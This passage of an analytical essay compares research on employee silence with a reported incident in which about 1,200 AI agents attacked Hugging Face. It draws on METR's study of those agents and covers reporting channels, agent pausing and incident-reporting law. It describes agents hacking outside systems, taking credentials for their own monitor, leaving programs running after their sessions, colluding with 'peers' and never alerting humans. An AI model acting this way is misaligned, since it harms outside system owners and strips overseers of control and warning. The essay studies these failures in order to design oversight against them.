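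## Reporting failures: who speaks up, to whom, and who must be told

An employee who checks carefully and finds a problem still has to tell someone who can stop it. Tips uncover more frauds than any other method, so organizations depend heavily on people willing to speak up. Many employees keep quiet or take their question to the wrong person, and none of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face told a human.

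### Why employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for business degrees. Thirty-four remembered an issue they thought important but felt unable to raise with their bosses. They most often avoided discussing the poor performance of a colleague or superior. The main reason they gave was fear that others would see them as negative, which would damage relationships they valued. One man said that after raising a concern he "was told to shut up" and could not risk his job by pursuing it.

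The study is small, and the volunteers knew its subject when they signed up. The 34 would include someone who had spoken up 19 times and kept quiet once, so the figure shows that keeping quiet is a common experience, but not how often people do it.

*Sounds of Silence*, by Morrison and Milliken, argues that silence can also spread through a whole organization. Managers dislike criticism, especially from below, and may assume that employees who object are only protecting themselves. Employees notice and tell each other stories about it. If someone criticizes a policy and then misses a promotion, colleagues may blame the criticism, even if it wasn't the cause. They come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and senior managers mistake their silence for agreement. Later research gives this account some support. NYU Stern describes an experiment and two surveys that linked silence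 to feeling powerless, and the link was much weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to input.

Employees who are afraid to speak up need a different remedy from those who think it is pointless, and a large survey of staff in England's National Health Service allows a rough comparison of the two problems. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026), 61.5 percent of staff in 2025 felt safe raising any concern, but only 47.6 percent believed their organization would act on it. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, puts the share who felt safe slightly lower, at about 60 percent. By either count, at least one employee in eight felt safe to speak up but was not confident that it would help. These people need to see what happened to the last concern somebody raised, because promising them protection would not achieve much.

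Fear of retaliation is often realistic, however. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) describes a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. Among those who knew of misconduct at work, 64 percent had reported it, and 46 percent of those who reported it said they had suffered for it. In the English health service, independent staff contacts called Freedom to Speak Up Guardians recorded such harm in only 2.6 percent of their cases. The two figures measure different things, and a guardian may record a case before any retaliation happens, so the true risk is hard to estimate.

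The guardians received 18,113 cases between April and September 2025. Only 17 percent involved patient safety, while 42 percent involved inappropriate attitudes or behavior. A bank or AI company that opens a similar reporting channel should expect many complaints unrelated to runaway processes, and it will need someone to sort them.

These findings also help explain why people so often ask the person who caused the problem about it. Control staff at Société Générale took their questions to Kerviel, and Dixon's accounting firm took one to Crundwell. Asking a colleague feels fair and doesn't require accusing anyone, whereas reporting to a superior raises the subject that Milliken and colleagues' interviewees most often avoided. It is safer to ask somebody who can check the answer independently, as Dixon's city clerk did when she went to the mayor.

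### When wrongdoing grows slowly

People may be less likely to object when wrongdoing grows in small steps. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) ran four laboratory studies in which participants had the job of catching other people's cheating. Participants were less likely to criticize cheating that got worse gradually than cheating that got worse all at once.

This fits the history of the O-rings, where each flight's damage looked much like damage that engineers had already accepted. A watchdog may fail to notice a small change, in which case better measurements would help. Or he may notice it but find it awkward to object to something only slightly worse than what he approved yesterday. That problem calls for a new reviewer, who has no earlier approval to defend.

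The experiments need more caution than most. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project in which her collaborators report who handled the data, includes this paper. The project covers her joint work generally, so the paper's inclusion doesn't imply a problem with its data.

An independent replication would be the best way to settle whether observers overlook gradual wrongdoing. The closest support comes from an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, in which people whose opportunities to cheat started small and grew cheated at twice the rate of people in the other conditions. That experiment tested potential cheaters rather than observers, so the claim about observers still depends heavily on case histories such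 as NASA's.

### Twelve hundred agents and no alert

METR searched the transcripts of agents that had used OpenAI's message board, looking for agents that had considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, and none of them told a human.

One of these agents wondered whether to report exposed credentials but decided this was not its task. Another recognized "a massive real HF security breach" and asked itself whether it could notify anyone, but concluded there was no user to tell. METR found that agents did not look for a way to report, even when they noted that they didn't have one.

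Some agents did raise concerns or ask for approval, but they went to other agents taking part in the same unauthorized activity. After one agent saw a private key in some logs, it posted on the message board calling for urgent containment. Another asked the board for permission to email a real researcher from a hacked computer. A third agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning deceiving a person to gain access, and the second agent dropped the idea.

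METR relied on an AI model to search the transcripts, so it may have missed some cases. It is very unlikely to have missed a successful alert, though, because someone at OpenAI would have received it.

It would be too simple to compare the agents' zero with the 64 percent of employees who said they had reported misconduct. Most of those employees had a boss to talk to, and 61 percent of all those surveyed said that their organization offered a confidential way to report. The reasons for silence also differ:

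| Reason for silence | Employees | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | 34 percent cited fear for their job | Not among the reasons METR found |
| No useful response expected | 34 percent doubted that their employer would act | Some saw no one to notify |
| Loyalty to colleagues | Some feared damaging relationships | Many wanted to help their "peers" |
| Someone else's responsibility | Not among the main reasons in these studies | One decided that reporting was not its task |

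The agents' loyalty may have come from their training. A researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, although METR did not investigate this. Other agents' example also influenced them. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Their number makes the silence more striking. If each of the 1,200 or so agents on the board had independently had a one in 1,000 chance of alerting a human, the chance of at least one alert would have been

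1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent. At one in 100, an alert would have been practically certain. This is why large conspiracies among people tend to leak. But nearly all of these agents were copies of the same model, so if one considered reporting to be outside its task, most of the others probably did too. The same similarity could be useful, because a change in training that made one copy more willing to report would affect them all.

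### A channel for agents

The simplest remedy would be to give every agent a tool for messaging a human incident team and instructions on when to use it. This would address two of the reasons METR found, that agents saw no way to report problems and thought reporting was not their job. The agents used the message board heavily, which suggests they would be willing to use a reporting channel if they had one.

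A reporting tool probably wouldn't be enough, either. Many agents recognized that hacking Hugging Face was wrong, but this rarely changed what they did. A report might also end the run before the agent had completed its task. If training scores undetected cheating higher than honest reporting, it will teach agents not to report, whatever their instructions. OpenAI plans to reward models for reporting broken tasks, which seems a sensible start, but telling a human that a task is impossible is easier than informing on other agents.

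An experiment could answer much of this question. A company could recreate the July test on a closed network, give half of the agents a reporting tool, and compare how soon a person learned of each group's behavior. It could also vary the instructions and the reward for reporting to find out which matters more.

Rewards would create their own problem, because an agent that earns points for reporting may report everything. Suppose a company gives *r* points for a report that proves correct and takes away *c* points for one that proves mistaken. An agent that thinks its suspicion has a probability *p* of being right gains on average by reporting when

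p × r > (1 − p) × c

which means when *p* is greater than *c* / (*r* + *c*). If the company wants to hear about anything with at least a 10 percent chance of being serious, it should make the reward nine times as large as the penalty. A heavier penalty for mistakes would reduce false reports but would also suppress some true ones, as retaliation does among employees.

False reports seem manageable. If 20,000 harmless agents each had a 1 percent chance of filing a mistaken report, staff would receive about 200, which would take 50 hours to check at 15 minutes each. Staff could also group reports by subject, so that sixty about the same message board would need only one investigation. The number of matching reports would help staff decide what to investigate first, though copies of one model can make the same mistake.

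A report should go first to a team inside the company that can check it. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, when testers told it to act boldly and gave it broad access to a computer, sometimes emailed journalists or the police about apparent wrongdoing by its users. An agent often has only part of the story, so such emails could seriously harm innocent people. But the internal team may prefer to keep an embarrassing problem quiet, so the company should store every report where an outside investigator can later read it.

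The agents must not be able to interfere with the channel either. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also had trouble with impersonation on their message board, and some began signing messages cryptographically. If agents could forge or delete reports, a reporting channel would be worse than having none, because staff would take a lack of reports as reassurance.

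### Sending an agent on leave

Compulsory leave exposes a fraud when it needs the fraudster's constant attention. Pausing an agent would probably reveal little by itself, because an agent does not have to intercept the mail every month and can continue where it stopped. Some of OpenAI's agents even left programs behind that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished running.

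Handing the work to another agent can be worse. On July 9, the agent that had started the board was running short of computing budget and passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent read in the notes that others had already inspected some code, and concluded that it did not need to check. It then coordinated hundreds of agents in the search for ways to cheat. Bank regulators try to prevent this mistake by telling banks not to let a substitute rely on the absent employee's instructions.

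A useful handover would go to a reviewer with the different job of comparing what the agent did with what its task allowed. The reviewer would need the original instructions and the full record of actions, and should read these before the agent's summary. The reviewer should preferably be a person or a different model. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the July transcripts, it found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, the model described an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

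The records must also be complete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Most of the transcripts METR studied were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computers had occasionally reset themselves. Anyone who plans to pause and review agents should first make sure the logs are stored outside the machines the agents control.

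OpenAI's agents also had something like an enforced absence, by accident. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. By early that day, all 11 agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity on the board fell sharply. The attack had also failed to achieve its goal, so the stop may not explain the whole decline. But the episode suggests that pausing a whole group would work better than pausing its members in turn, because members that are still running can continue the work.

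If an agent manages money or holds long-lasting credentials, a company could pause it regularly at unpredictable times. Each pause should be long enough for pending transactions to settle, while a reviewer reconciles the accounts without the agent's help. The company would lose some of the agent's work and need a way to handle urgent business, as it does when an employee is on vacation. Most test agents run for only a few hours or days, so for them it is more practical to stop everything between test rounds, replace shared credentials and examine any storage that several agents could write to. Erasing that storage is not enough unless someone also finds out what the agents used it for, as OpenAI's rebuilt package store showed.

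### What companies must report

A company that learns what its agents did must then decide whether to tell anyone outside. The strictest duty to report is in the European Union, where Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Models that pose systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures could cause widespread harm. The code of practice that accompanies the law sets the deadlines, which Nolan gives as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe.

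Whether the duty covers unreleased models is disputed. The Next Web points out that the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. But METR estimated that about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had to report the attack if one released model is enough for the law to cover an incident, but if regulators must consider each model separately, the duty might cover only Sol's small part in it.

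The second reading would make the law much less useful. Agents share tools and information, so one model's actions may make little sense without knowing what another did. A rule that applies only after release would also miss problems during training, which is when OpenAI's first message board appeared and when Alibaba's agent reportedly mined cryptocurrency. But a company can hardly report every unsuccessful attempt by an agent to get around a restriction during training. Companies should have to report any case where an agent reaches an outside system without permission, whether or not the model is on sale, because the harm to the system's owner is the same.

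The European Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report about the German wiki, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the reporting deadline. In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could clarify how far the law applies to internal testing, but they can take a long time.

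American law requires less. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done on the wiki. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

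State officials have used their general legal powers instead. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Such demands can reveal much more than a brief incident report, but officials can make them only once they know that something happened. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack he and Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

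### Voluntary disclosure and its critics

When the wiki episode became public, OpenAI argued that it resembled misaligned behavior the company had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. OpenAI promised a reporting framework, which it published in mid-September.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies take the lead on reporting. AI models often behave in unintended ways, mostly without consequences, and a badly written law could send regulators too many trivial reports. A company that fears punishment may also investigate less, or involve lawyers more in writing up its findings. METR similarly worries about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers.

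Companies decide whether to disclose problems much as employees decide whether to report them, and the research on employee silence suggests that companies may also stay quiet if they expect disclosure to hurt them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and then faced subpoenas, lawsuits and a Senate hearing. It kept quiet about the wiki and faced nothing comparable over it until Reuters published the story. Another company comparing these outcomes might well conclude that silence is safer.

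Critics say this is why disclosure should be compulsory. Johnston told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that broader laws would make sure the public heard about the next incident, whichever company it involved. David Krueger, the University of Montreal researcher, wants dozens of independent investigators with as much time and access as they need. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did.

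The critics have the better argument about serious incidents. A voluntary system lets the party with the most to lose decide whether to report, and OpenAI's silence about the wiki is a fair example. Delangue's proposal goes too far, though, because full transcripts could contain working attack methods and private data. If companies kept detailed records for investigators, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, that would give much of the same benefit with less risk. Regulators could also reduce the incentive to stay silent by treating prompt, honest reports more leniently than incidents they discover themselves.

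Even a strict reporting law depends on what employees tell their own company. At OpenAI, one team knew about the message board, but more than a month later that information had not reached the leaders of the incident response. In late August, OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds when a model misbehaves in training or testing. If the legal deadline starts only when senior managers learn of an incident, a company with poor internal reporting gets more time than one whose staff speak up. Regulators should start the clock when any responsible employee recognizes the problem, which would give managers a reason to find out sooner.
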